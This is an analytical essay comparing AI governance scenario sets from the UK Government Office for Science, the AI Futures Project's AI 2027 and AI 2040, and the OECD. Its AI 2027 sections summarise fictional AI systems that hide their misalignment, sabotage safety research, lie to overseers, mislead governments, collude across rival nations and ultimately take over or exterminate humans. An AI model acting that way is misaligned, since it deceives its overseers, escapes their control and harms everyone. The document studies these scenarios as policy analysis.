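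These are sensible questions for a health department, but the original axes do not cover them, so the published scores cannot be used to answer them. A country could buy all its medical AI from abroad because it trusts its allies, or because it has no choice. It could also have an excellent regulator and still have unsafe systems. Another department could just as reasonably put regulation under adoption, and the two departments' scenarios would then vary different things despite nominally sharing a baseline.

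### Security and cooperation rise together

In the order of the first table, the scenarios score 4, 2, 5, 4 and 1 for security and 3, 2, 5, 1 and 1 for cooperation. The third scenario has both the most secure AI and the best cooperation, while the fifth has the lowest score on both.

A correlation coefficient measures the strength of this pattern. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. The average score is 3.2 for security and 2.4 for cooperation. Multiplying each scenario's differences from the two averages and adding the five results gives 7.6. The largest possible total for scores with this much spread is about 11.0, so the correlation is 7.6 divided by 11.0, or 0.69. The same calculation for safety and cooperation in the 2023 set gives 0.22.

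The authors picked the five points by hand, so the correlation can illustrate the set's design but proves nothing about the world. It also depends heavily on single points, falling to 0.41 without Augmented Growth and rising to 0.96 without Transformation Economy.

The increase in the correlation since 2023 comes from two changes. Three pairs of safety and cooperation scores are the same in both sets: 4 and 3, 2 and 2, and 1 and 1. Knife's Edge, with 4 and 2, is no longer a separate scenario, and Augmented Growth, with 5 and 5, is new. That exchange alone would have raised the correlation to 0.51. The rest of the increase came from the scenario about job losses, whose security score fell from 5 to 4 when AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy.

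The new scenario, Augmented Growth, also weakened the correlation between capability and cooperation. In the first set, cooperation was best where AI was weakest, and the correlation was −0.79. In the revised set it is −0.29, because Augmented Growth combines capable AI with the highest cooperation score. Readers are now less likely to conclude that governments can agree only about weak AI, but they may be more likely to conclude that secure AI depends on agreement between governments.

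In 2023 the experts thought safety was more likely if countries agreed on safety processes. The Government Office for Science put this more firmly in 2026, writing that security "cannot be guaranteed unilaterally" and requires internationally agreed standards. It expects low cooperation to lead to duplicated or conflicting standards and a race in which developers disregard security.

But the same notes allow for influence in the other direction, since poor security could push governments to cooperate. This happens in Augmented Growth, where dangerous incidents come first, then governments negotiate and developers make technical progress, and by 2030 both scores are high. A reader who sees only the final scores could mistakenly think cooperation came first.

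Some of the correlation also comes from overlap between the two axes. The Government Office for Science says in its glossary that axes should be independent, which should at least mean that they measure different things. Independent axes can still influence one another, because eliminating incoherent combinations depends on such influences. Here, however, the balance between cyber attackers and defenders counts towards both scores. In Slow Burn, defensive AI keeps pace with attackers, which helps explain the 4 for security. The same defences stop international tensions from escalating, which helps explain the 3 for cooperation. In Open Frontier, attackers have the advantage, and cyberwarfare makes both scores worse.

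Transformation Economy is the exception, with a 4 for security and a 1 for cooperation. In this scenario, developers have used technical research, without common standards, to make AI systems that mostly do what their operators intend. Serious misuse continues, and nobody can enforce the new techniques worldwide. Even so, the scenario is hard to reconcile with the statement that security requires international agreement, unless the word "guaranteed" is read very strictly.

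The revision's notes on distribution suggest an explanation, which is that concentrated access should improve security because developers of closed models can apply more safeguards. When two companies supply nearly everyone and open-weight models are about 18 months behind, those companies' safety practices protect most users without any treaty. The drawback is dependence on the two companies and on the government that can put pressure on them. British officials can therefore weigh security through agreement against security through a dominant ally, which is probably the most useful contrast in the set.

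Neither edition has a scenario for the opposite case, in which governments agree on standards but AI remains insecure. Yet the world described in Augmented Growth must go through such a period. After the first serious incidents, governments would have written rules that developers were still working out how to meet, and regulators would have to decide what to allow in the meantime. The scenario is set in 2030, when most of this period is over.

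## AI 2027 and AI 2040: governance as a decision inside a story

The Government Office for Science described the world in 2030, so it could pass quickly over how governments got there, but a branching narrative has to tell the steps in order. *AI 2027* follows the arrival of superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) almost month by month, and splits into two endings in October 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI.

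AI 2027 has no axes. Its authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times until they had a story they found plausible, which ended in a race and human extinction. They added the second ending because they also wanted to show "a more hopeful way things could end" from roughly the same premises.

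AI 2027's race ending was a best guess, made in April 2025, at what would happen. Its slowdown ending starts from the same point, but the outcome was chosen first, and the story then follows the path most likely to leave humans in control.

### One history up to October 2027

The leading American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research and pulls ahead of its American competitors. China has about a tenth of the world's computing power for AI. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalise Chinese AI research around one company, DeepCent, and early in 2027 China steals the weights of an OpenBrain model, the learned numbers that make the model work. The American government responds by working more closely with OpenBrain, requiring security clearances for its staff and later wiretapping them.

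Attempts at regulation and diplomacy come too late or fail. In July 2027 OpenBrain's American competitors, seeing that they are losing, ask for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the President's support. In August American diplomats consider what an arms-control treaty for AI might look like. Chinese diplomats make overtures, but these lead to nothing because officials in Washington would rather extend the American lead.

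In September OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned, with goals its developers did not intend, and is quietly sabotaging research that might expose them. The company's safety researchers have suspicious test results but no proof. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends out subpoenas. European leaders demand a pause, as do India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials, who manage the project together.

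The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 internally. The worried researchers want to stop. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would lose the American lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or obtained a last-minute treaty.

The story forks when the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing sides would account for the difference. AI 2027 explains the vote to slow down by public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. Both are already present before the fork, so a reader can't learn from it what would tip such a committee.

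### What follows from each vote

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and the Chinese leader, afraid of both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and the race continues. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing, and both countries arm. In 2029 they agree to stop and to replace their AI systems with a common successor, Consensus-1. But the two AI systems design Consensus-1 to serve themselves, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological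 weapons.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies and get the system shut down. The replacement, Safer-1, is less capable, but it reasons in English that people can read.

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. To protect the project, the President closes the advanced AI projects of five competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave,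 and members can read the logs of one another's use of the AI.

Diplomacy fails here too. In December 2027 the US and Chinese governments consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. They adopt none of these, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the technical checks. In February 2028 the President chooses "We win, they lose" over a compromise with China.

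The treaty comes in July 2028, after DeepCent's AI secretly offers OpenBrain's AI a deal at China's expense. The two systems draft a public treaty as cover for the deal, and both governments accept the treaty and start replacing their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI. In 2030, AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government, and other countries join a world government under obvious American control.

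| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | The committee keeps Agent-4 in use and gives its successor more autonomy | The same committee has Agent-4 shut down; the government merges the leading companies |
| US–China agreement | The US refuses a pause in 2027; treaty in 2029 | Talks fail in 2027; treaty in 2028 |
| Who knows the real terms | Only the AI systems | The AI systems and the American leadership |
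| Rivalry | Military build-up until the treaty | Sabotage, export controls and a military build-up until the treaty, then American dominance |
| Alignment | Both countries' AI systems are misaligned | The American system is aligned, the Chinese one is not |
| Result | Human extinction | Humans survive, with great power in the hands of a small committee |

### The same treaty twice

Both endings include nearly the same US–China treaty. AI systems draft it, both countries replace their chips under international monitoring, and the new AI is called Consensus-1. In the race ending, the treaty protects no one because both of the systems that drafted it are misaligned. In the slowdown ending, it works for the Americans because their system is aligned with them and reports the whole negotiation to the White House. So the endings differ in how the American committee uses its authority and in whether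 engineers then succeed in aligning the AI.

Every attempt by human diplomats to reach a treaty fails before the AI systems take over the bargaining, so neither ending tests a treaty that people negotiated and could check for themselves. The endings therefore are not evidence that treaties matter little.

Labels designed for scenarios that describe a single year have to be applied carefully to AI 2027, because a factor can change value partway through an ending. At the fork, AI 2027 varies only domestic regulation, through one oversight decision. It holds rivalry and coordination fixed. In both versions, DeepCent is two months behind and no agreement exists when the committee votes, though each ending later reaches a treaty. The date of the treaty and the fate of the Chinese government are outcomes.

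Until the treaties, the two endings of *AI 2027* roughly match two futures with international conflict, one with light domestic rules and one with tight state control. A single cooperation–conflict axis would merge these futures, but only one of the endings leads to extinction, which is a good argument for keeping domestic regulation separate from rivalry.

### Futures missing from the fork

AI 2027 ties the committee's vote to a technical result. When the committee continues, the safety fixes fail, and when it slows down, a new training method works within a few months. Two votes and two technical results allow four stories, but AI 2027 leaves out the one where the committee slows down and still loses control, and the one where it races and is lucky. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the slowdown ending is far too hopeful. If he is right, the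 first of the missing stories is the one to write.

Kokotajlo and colleagues partly anticipate this kind of objection in an appendix. They call slowing down better than racing, but they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending and deny that the slowdown ending is a plan. This fairly answers anyone who reads it as advice. However, the disclaimer does not make the technical success more likely, and a reader who sees only these two endings can easily conclude that one cautious vote is enough.

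The vote might also never have happened. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, in which case the committee would have had no memo to debate.

AI 2027 also has no law that binds AI developers before the crisis, though Congress investigates and, in the slowdown ending, pays displaced workers. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it then defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British government knew nothing about the systems that mattered. A law covering internal use would have let outsiders examine Agent-4's predecessors months before the leak, and Agent-4 itself before OpenBrain started using it.

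No multilateral regime takes hold in AI 2027. The summits of October 2027 produce nothing, and the one worldwide institution appears only at the end, under American control. The US and China don't go to war in either ending, although the AI Futures Project lists war, a deal and "effective surrender" as the three ways a race to superintelligence could end. Both endings include a deal, and the slowdown version ends in something like a Chinese surrender.

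Finally, neither ending of *AI 2027* has a lasting balance between several developers. OpenBrain is far ahead of its American competitors in the race ending and absorbs them in the other. A 2026 follow-up scenario about competing AI systems changes both the number of leading companies and the competence of the US government. Both are useful to vary, because *AI 2027* gives them one value each. But because they change together, readers cannot tell how much of any difference in the outcome comes from competition between companies and how much from better officials. Separating the two effects would take at least two more stories, one with several leading companies and the original government, and one with a single leader and the altered government.

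### Plan A, a recommended slowdown

*AI 2027* left open what governments ought to do. Its team, the AI Futures Project, answered that question in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which it presents as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the main story, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that the team recommends carrying out the plan and predicts what would happen if governments did.

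In the story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 election. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains why China accepts. China shares the American worries about speed and social disruption, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would suit it.

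Each government can check that the other is complying. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, publicly declare their major purchases and sales. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, but companies keep running existing models on machines fitted with devices that can reveal any new training. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Most of the world then joins the agreement, which becomes a body called the Consortium.

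Training starts again in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. Developers publish almost all their research, though customers' use of AI stays private. Companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders. Progress has to be reversible.

If the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it and would race faster than before. The plan would therefore let each side destroy the other's new computing power. China would build data centres in Canada, within reach of the United States, and the United States would build in Mongolia, within reach of China. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) also lists kill switches that the rival controls. The plan's name for this arrangement, "mutually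 assured compute destruction", comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

In AI 2040, AI systems reach the level of top human experts in 2035, and governments pause development at that level. Researchers spend the next few years working on alignment with extensive help from those systems. In 2040, regulators begin to let developers build more capable systems.

The length of the delay is a compromise, and Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons against waiting much longer. Arms-control agreements tend to weaken over time, as the US–Russian limits on nuclear weapons did. A country that had hidden a small share of its chips might build something dangerous with them in a little over a decade. Better hardware would also make illegal training easier to hide.

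The United States and China remain rivals throughout Plan A. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the size of the American economy relative to the Chinese one would increase about ninefold in ten years. Alexander thinks a gap like that could start another arms race, so the plan restricts economic growth as well as AI. Each country's armed forces would also keep preparing offensive options. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes Plan A as an arms control deal, and the description fits because the plan combines strict domestic rules, a strong agreement and intense distrust. Augmented Growth, in the UK's revised set, only came close to that combination.

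### Domestic rules in Plan A

In the Consortium, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what was happening, so there would be no single world regulator. National regulators would judge safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and decide when to raise or lower the limits on development. Governments would also sell permits for computing power and robots and pay most of the money to citizens as a dividend, because few people would still have jobs by the late 2030s.

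Some smaller measures could start before any treaty. According to 80,000 Hours, they include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

The scenario describes the treaty in far more detail than the domestic institutions that would have to carry it out. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), the AI Futures Project says it is "especially uncertain" about American domestic governance and asks others to propose a regulator that industry cannot capture. It published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, a month after the scenario.

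In Plan A, the treaty comes first and leads to serious domestic regulation. By late July 2026, Kokotajlo had reversed that order and thought the United States should regulate at home first, then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China. If so, a president could start without waiting for Beijing. But if Chinese companies can advance on their own, the United States would be giving up its lead in the hope of an agreement. Half of the Oversight Committee's argument in *AI 2027* was about that risk.

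### The other plans

The scenario also sketches what else an American president might do in 2029. In Plan B, the president forms a coalition against China and merges the main American AI projects into one under presidential control. Coalition members get access to the best AI if they accept American rules. The United States then sabotages Chinese development to gain time for safety work. One variant uses physical attacks, and another uses only cyberattacks and interference with supply chains. The sabotage escalates until, by 2031, the president has to choose between handing control to the AI systems and moving towards war.

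In Plan C, the leading developer uses part of its lead to work on safety. The president promises strong regulation and negotiates for a year. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal, but China insists on inspecting American data centres and the United States refuses. The leading company pauses briefly, its competitors narrow the gap, and it resumes development. *AI 2040* then refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and calls the plan better than an outright race but "still a bad plan".

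Plan D continues the race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources spent on safety. Plan S stops progress in the most capable AI for at least a few years. Its variants set different conditions for resuming work, such as a breakthrough in alignment or reliable lie detectors.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared most of these plans in a supplement that treats a version of Plan C with domestic regulation as a separate plan, C+. The table gives Lifland's estimates of the chance that humanity avoids a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. Hamamoto reports both sets of figures.

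| Plan | Domestic regulation | International coordination | Rivalry | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Strict | US–China treaty, then most countries | Continues under inspection | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | State control of the merged American project | Coalition without China | Sabotage and risk of war | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | Used to gain time | No treaty with China | Export controls | 45% | 8–25% |
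| C: spend the lead | None; the leading developer slows itself | Talks fail | China closes the gap | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | Little or none | None | Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| S: halt | Ban on frontier progress | Depends on the variant | Depends on the variant | No estimate | No separate figure |

The odds of Plan A vary slightly with how it is defined. 80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". On either range, the authors think their own recommendation is unlikely and the race is the most likely path.

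Lifland gives Plan C, which leads into the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a 40% chance of avoiding a takeover, but is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The estimate clarifies Harms's objection, because it makes the hopeful ending the less likely result of Plan C.

The plans on this list mostly differ in several factors at once. Moving from Plan D to Plan A changes both domestic regulation and coordination, and Plan B changes all three factors. The president picks a whole package, which is realistic but makes it hard to see the effect of any one part.

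The AI Futures Project comes closest to treating domestic regulation as a separate variable in C and C+, which differ mainly in that C+ adds such regulation. This raises the estimated chance of avoiding takeover from 40% to 45%. Going from C+ to A, which adds a verified treaty and open research, raises it by another 27 points. Lifland evidently expects much more from agreement with China than from American rules alone. The comparison is imperfect because C+ also includes measures such as export controls, and nobody has estimated how much of the 27 points comes from publishing research, which a country could in principle require without a treaty.

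Every plan starts from distrust between the US and China, so the list has no future in which the two settle their differences before deciding what to do about AI. The US also makes the choice in every plan, while China responds and countries such as Britain and Japan can only lobby.

The AI Futures Project would like someone to write out several other candidates in full, including a domestic-first version of Plan A, a treaty limiting the number of AI chips, and a joint international project with all competitors kept well behind it. The chip treaty would address a criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra computing power that Plan A allows "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the rules broke down. The team accepts that limiting chips would help with this and might be easier to enforce.

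AI 2040 favors Plan A over a halt less strongly than the titles suggest. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author called Plan S, the halt, a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

### Verification and bargaining

Friedman's main objection to Plan A, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises but cannot settle what each country should promise. To attract China, Plan A offers access to American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and a lasting place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington would least like to make. But Beijing would see a treaty that preserved a decisive American lead as containment backed by inspections.

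A deal needs terms that both governments prefer to having no deal. Good inspections can remove the fear of cheating, but they will not produce a treaty if the two sides still disagree about who should be ahead in ten years. Friedman adds that other countries have bargaining power too. Taiwan makes many of the chips, a Dutch company makes the machines for producing the most advanced ones, and Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host data centres that foreign powers might destroy.

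*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) considers disputes that arise after the deal is signed. In Plan A, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on systems that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. The critic points out that treaties are normally meant to replace calls like this with a procedure. Without one, two governments that disagree have few options between an angry phone call and destroying each other's most valuable computers.

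One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better institution if somebody designed one. The author argued that even without one, open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation. That is reasonable as a comparison with an unrestrained race. But the critic answered that the missing procedure would stop governments from signing at all, and the author's reply doesn't resolve that problem.

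The threat of destruction may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Each side knows that the other can detect a missile launch by radar, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. The same critic suggests that China might gain from destroying both countries' chips if its economy depended on them less. Friedman worries that a government expecting to lose its data centres in a crisis would be tempted to strike first.

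Both sides in this dispute accept that China's interest in a deal depends on how far behind it is. The author who replied conceded that if China caught up, the argument that it would want a treaty would be much weaker, though the United States would then want one more. The author wrote that, in general, the party that is falling behind has more reason to agree, which implies that the leader has less. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, which the team had already written, China offers large concessions and the President refuses because America is winning.

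Plan A argues in some detail that China would accept the offer, but it assumes good American judgement. As Astral Codex Ten explains, America in this story makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their interests. That assumption is legitimate in a recommendation to American policymakers, who can choose to act wisely, but it means the story cannot test whether a president with a two-month or eight-month lead would make the offer. According to Friedman, the authors put the chance that the treaty would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

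Friedman would start with much smaller commitments: crisis hotlines, human control over nuclear decisions, limited access to declared civilian data centres, and some relief from export controls in return. Domestic laws would have to be strong enough to survive a change of president. This programme doesn't require a sudden change of attitude in Washington or inspectors in almost every data centre, and Plan A would be a distant possibility at the end of it. Nobody at the AI Futures Project has written a scenario about that future, although Kokotajlo has moved closer to it by favouring domestic regulation first.

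## OECD scenarios: capability first, governance postponed

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, has published a set of scenarios in which no government makes any choices. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers only how capable the best AI systems might be by 2030. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, every plan begins with a choice by the American president. The UK sets combine capability and cooperation in one framework, but only capability varies in the OECD's. The OECD's advisers had argued about this limit before the scenarios were written, and some of them wanted governance included.

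### Four speeds of progress

In Progress Stalls, the best AI of 2030 is much like the best AI of 2025. In Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant that handles well-defined tasks of a few hours or days, while people review its important decisions. In Progress Continues, it can do many professional projects that would take a person a month, if the work is entirely digital. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities.

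Each scenario has a score on each of nine OECD indicators that compare AI with people: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. A score of 5 means roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

The OECD paper also extrapolates a trend in software engineering. The length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs, had been doubling about every seven months. Progress Continues keeps that pace. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10% less time. In Progress Stalls, there is only one more doubling.

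| Scenario | Average of the nine scores in 2030 | Software task completed half the time, mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 2.4 | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | 2.9 | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | 3.7 | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress Accelerates | 4.8 | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

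None of the nine scores falls from one scenario to the next, so the four scenarios form a single progression in capability. Each has two variants, some of which are stronger or weaker in particular skills. Where progress has otherwise stalled, AI as a Narrow Tool gets better at problem solving and Simple AI Agents get better at checking their own work. The variants of Progress Slows are Simple Robots and Socially-Limited AI. Those of Progress Continues are Forgetful AI, which has weak memory, and Digital-Only AI, which has weak physical skills. The fourth scenario's variants are artificial general intelligence, which scores 5 on everything, and superintelligence, which exceeds 5 on all but the two physical indicators.

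According to the OECD (2024) summary of a June 2024 meeting, a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures had suggested something similar, "mediocre futures" in which a few capabilities advance dramatically and the rest stay as they are, so that analysts could see what each change does. The same method would work for governance if analysts changed one law or treaty and left the rest of the story alone. But all 108 scores across the twelve stories in the 2026 paper are for capabilities.

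The evidence behind the scores ends in October 2025. AI systems have since advanced well beyond where they would be in the Progress Stalls scenario.

### Policy as a possible cause of everything

Hobbs and colleagues explain how the world might reach each scenario. They start with technical causes, which are whether larger training runs continue to produce gains and whether researchers find new methods. They then give other causes in a single sentence. In the scenario where progress stalls, this could also happen because investment collapsed, the public became cautious, or policy "deliberately or unintentionally stalls development". Nearly the same sentence appears in the other three scenarios, where policy slows, supports or speeds development. Policy is therefore a possible cause of all four scenarios, but Hobbs and colleagues never name a policy that would lead to one scenario rather than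 another.

The OECD paper gives regulation and geopolitics a little more room in a short section on social and economic influences. Geopolitical fragmentation could restrict access to computing power, data and skilled people, or it could prompt governments to invest heavily. The first would presumably slow AI and the second speed it up, and the paper calls both the direction and the size of such effects uncertain. Its most concrete example of outside resistance is that Google stopped building a data centre in Chile after concerns about its water use. The paper mentions neither export controls nor armed conflict.

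Leaving out export controls is easier to defend than it looks, because the scenarios describe the best AI systems anywhere, and the limits on growth they cover, such as electricity, chip production and data, are global. The American chip rule of November 2026 restricts particular companies. If American developers build the leading systems, their Chinese competitors could lose much of their computing power and none of the 108 scores would change. But rivalry can still decide who has the most capable AI, and a defence ministry needs to know that as well as what the AI can do.

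War is harder to leave out, even from a set concerned only with capability. Fighting over Taiwan would cut the supply of advanced chips and slow developers everywhere, so war belongs among the causes of Progress Stalls.

None of the five scenarios includes regulation, coordination or rivalry. Yet Progress Continues still relies on assumptions about them, because it extends a trend that formed while governments mostly let AI companies build what they could afford. That trend is unlikely to survive a treaty like the one in Plan A. Adding such a treaty to the extrapolation would mean changing the doubling time, and the results are very sensitive to that. The paper describes its 10% speed-up as relatively arbitrary. With 30%, Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027, and with 3%, in 2034.

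### Why the technology came first

The expert group decided to focus on capability over the course of two meetings. In November 2024, according to the OECD (2025), members broadly agreed that the group should concentrate on what it did best, which included scenarios. They discussed one set of scenarios that would explore how AI's capabilities might develop, and another that would build on the first to explore effects on areas such as healthcare, education or energy. One expert argued that people have to understand the technology before they can predict its effects or identify the policy issues.

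On 17 March 2025 Michael Schönstein, a co-chair of the group and an official in the German chancellery, presented a plan for four capability levels, from a plateau to a "transformative advance". According to the OECD's summary of the discussion, several experts thought the scope too limited because the scenarios mostly followed a straight line of rising capability, and wanted to consider other variables, including geopolitics, economics and the type of AI governance in place. Others added that it would be difficult to draw policy conclusions without knowing the circumstances in which people develop and use the systems.

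Others wanted to limit the variables tightly, arguing that AI scenarios need boundaries to be rigorous and comparable. The proposed compromise was to begin with technical scenarios and, "for practical purposes", leave out how widely the systems are deployed, in what context, and who has access. Later work could add those variables. Some experts also suggested that the limits of capability may be easier to predict than deployment or effects on society, which involve further uncertainties.

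The argument from rigour has held up fairly well. Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against the plausibility of each scenario. This would have been much harder if each scenario had also included an election, a treaty and a trade war. Readers can see which evidence supports each scenario and dispute it point by point.

The argument that governance is harder to predict than capability is weaker. The nine specialists interviewed for the paper, chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, had little confidence in their own predictions, and the published scenarios range from no progress to superintelligence. Whether a given country will license AI developers in 2030 may be no harder to predict. Besides, uncertainty about governance is a reason to vary it across scenarios.

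Diplomacy may have mattered too, although the meeting summary doesn't mention it. Delegations from nine countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, contributed to the paper, and scenarios about which governments start a trade war would have been more awkward to circulate than scenarios about robots.

The group's March plan included assessing how likely each scenario was and what it would imply for policy. The finished paper gives no likelihoods, and its policy advice is that governments should consider the full range of trajectories. The experts who doubted that policy conclusions would follow from capability alone seem to have been right.

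The February 2026 paper covers only the first stage. It announces no second stage, and it refers readers to a 2024 OECD document for regulation and geopolitics. The March proposal had not promised a second stage either, saying only that future work "could" consider the missing variables.

### Governance in the group's earlier work

The group's earlier work did cover governance. In 2023 the OECD surveyed the group's members on 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions, and staff turned those rated most important, and reasonably open to government action, into a table of desirable and undesirable futures. The table, which the OECD (2024) published with its summary of the September 2023 meeting, separates domestic regulation from coordination on the desirable side, where control over high-risk models is one future and international cooperation on safe and ethical AI is another. On the undesirable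 side, it merges rivalry with failed coordination in a single entry, in which international competition causes a race to the bottom on safety and also prevents "collaboration on shared rules".

Hamish Hobbs, later the lead author of the 2026 paper, told the group that these futures would become scenarios for an exercise that November. Members would use them to work out which policies lead towards the good futures and away from the bad ones.

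At the same meeting, one expert gave a reason to think that regulation and coordination are hard to separate. The expert argued that to regulate AI, a government needs technical capacity and a budget, legal authority to impose penalties, political support, and enough international collaboration to prevent "substitution effects", which presumably means companies or customers moving to countries with looser rules. This is a good argument that strict regulation works better with coordination, but it does not show that strict regulation cannot exist without it. A scenario in which a country passes a tough law and its developers leave would be useful to anyone drafting such a law.

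The group's main product was the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024, which lists ten priorities under each heading. According to the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, one of the ten risks is a competitive race in which companies and countries put speed before safety. Another is that governments' rules cannot keep up with the technology, leaving it unclear who is liable for harm. The policy actions also treat these issues separately. One is to establish clear rules, especially on liability, and another is to reduce racing through global safety standards agreed between governments.

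These lists separate domestic regulation from rivalry, which the UK sets do not. Their treatment of coordination is less careful, since it appears mainly as a remedy for racing. The entry on racing also groups companies with countries, although the remedies can differ. A national regulator could slow a race between two companies in its territory without consulting anyone abroad, but slowing a race between states requires at least two governments.

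Separating factors is also much easier in a list, where an extra risk takes one more paragraph, than in a scenario set, where every extra axis multiplies the number of possible scenarios.

### The 2024 scenarios for global governance

The expert group's scenarios were also a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group, a forum for member governments, on the futures of global AI governance. Canada and Greece co-chaired the meeting, which took place on 15 and 16 October 2024 and focused on emerging and developing economies (OECD, 2024). Representatives of business, trade unions and non-member countries joined the first part.

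Participants discussed four scenarios, which the OECD (2024) based loosely on a two-by-two matrix whose axes are "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". In the ideal scenario the global governance system achieves both, in the worst it achieves neither, and in the remaining two it pursues one at the expense of the other.

These axes describe what governance achieves but not how. AI could be safe because every country has a strict regulator, because the great powers have signed a treaty, or because one country dominates the industry and happens to be careful. All three cases would sit at the same end of the first axis, so the matrix does not distinguish domestic regulation from coordination. Rivalry is not an axis. It is at most an outcome, since participants discussed "managing evolving global power dynamics" as part of a theme in each of the four scenarios.

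The matrix does raise the question of who is left out of international cooperation, which a cooperation axis would hide. Governments might cooperate closely on safety by keeping powerful AI in a few trusted countries, and a developing country could reasonably regard that as a bad result. In the UK sets, such an agreement would score high on cooperation and count as a success.

### Supplying the missing assumption

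Because the OECD scenarios differ only in AI capability, a government can test different policies within each one. It can run Progress Continues with and without strict licensing of developers, and attribute the difference in outcomes to the licences. The 2026 UK scenarios do not allow this, because their most capable AI appears only in Take-Off, alongside an arms race and the lowest cooperation score. Officials therefore cannot tell which problems come from the technology and which from the politics. Progress Accelerates describes very powerful AI without implying that it has to arrive during an arms race.

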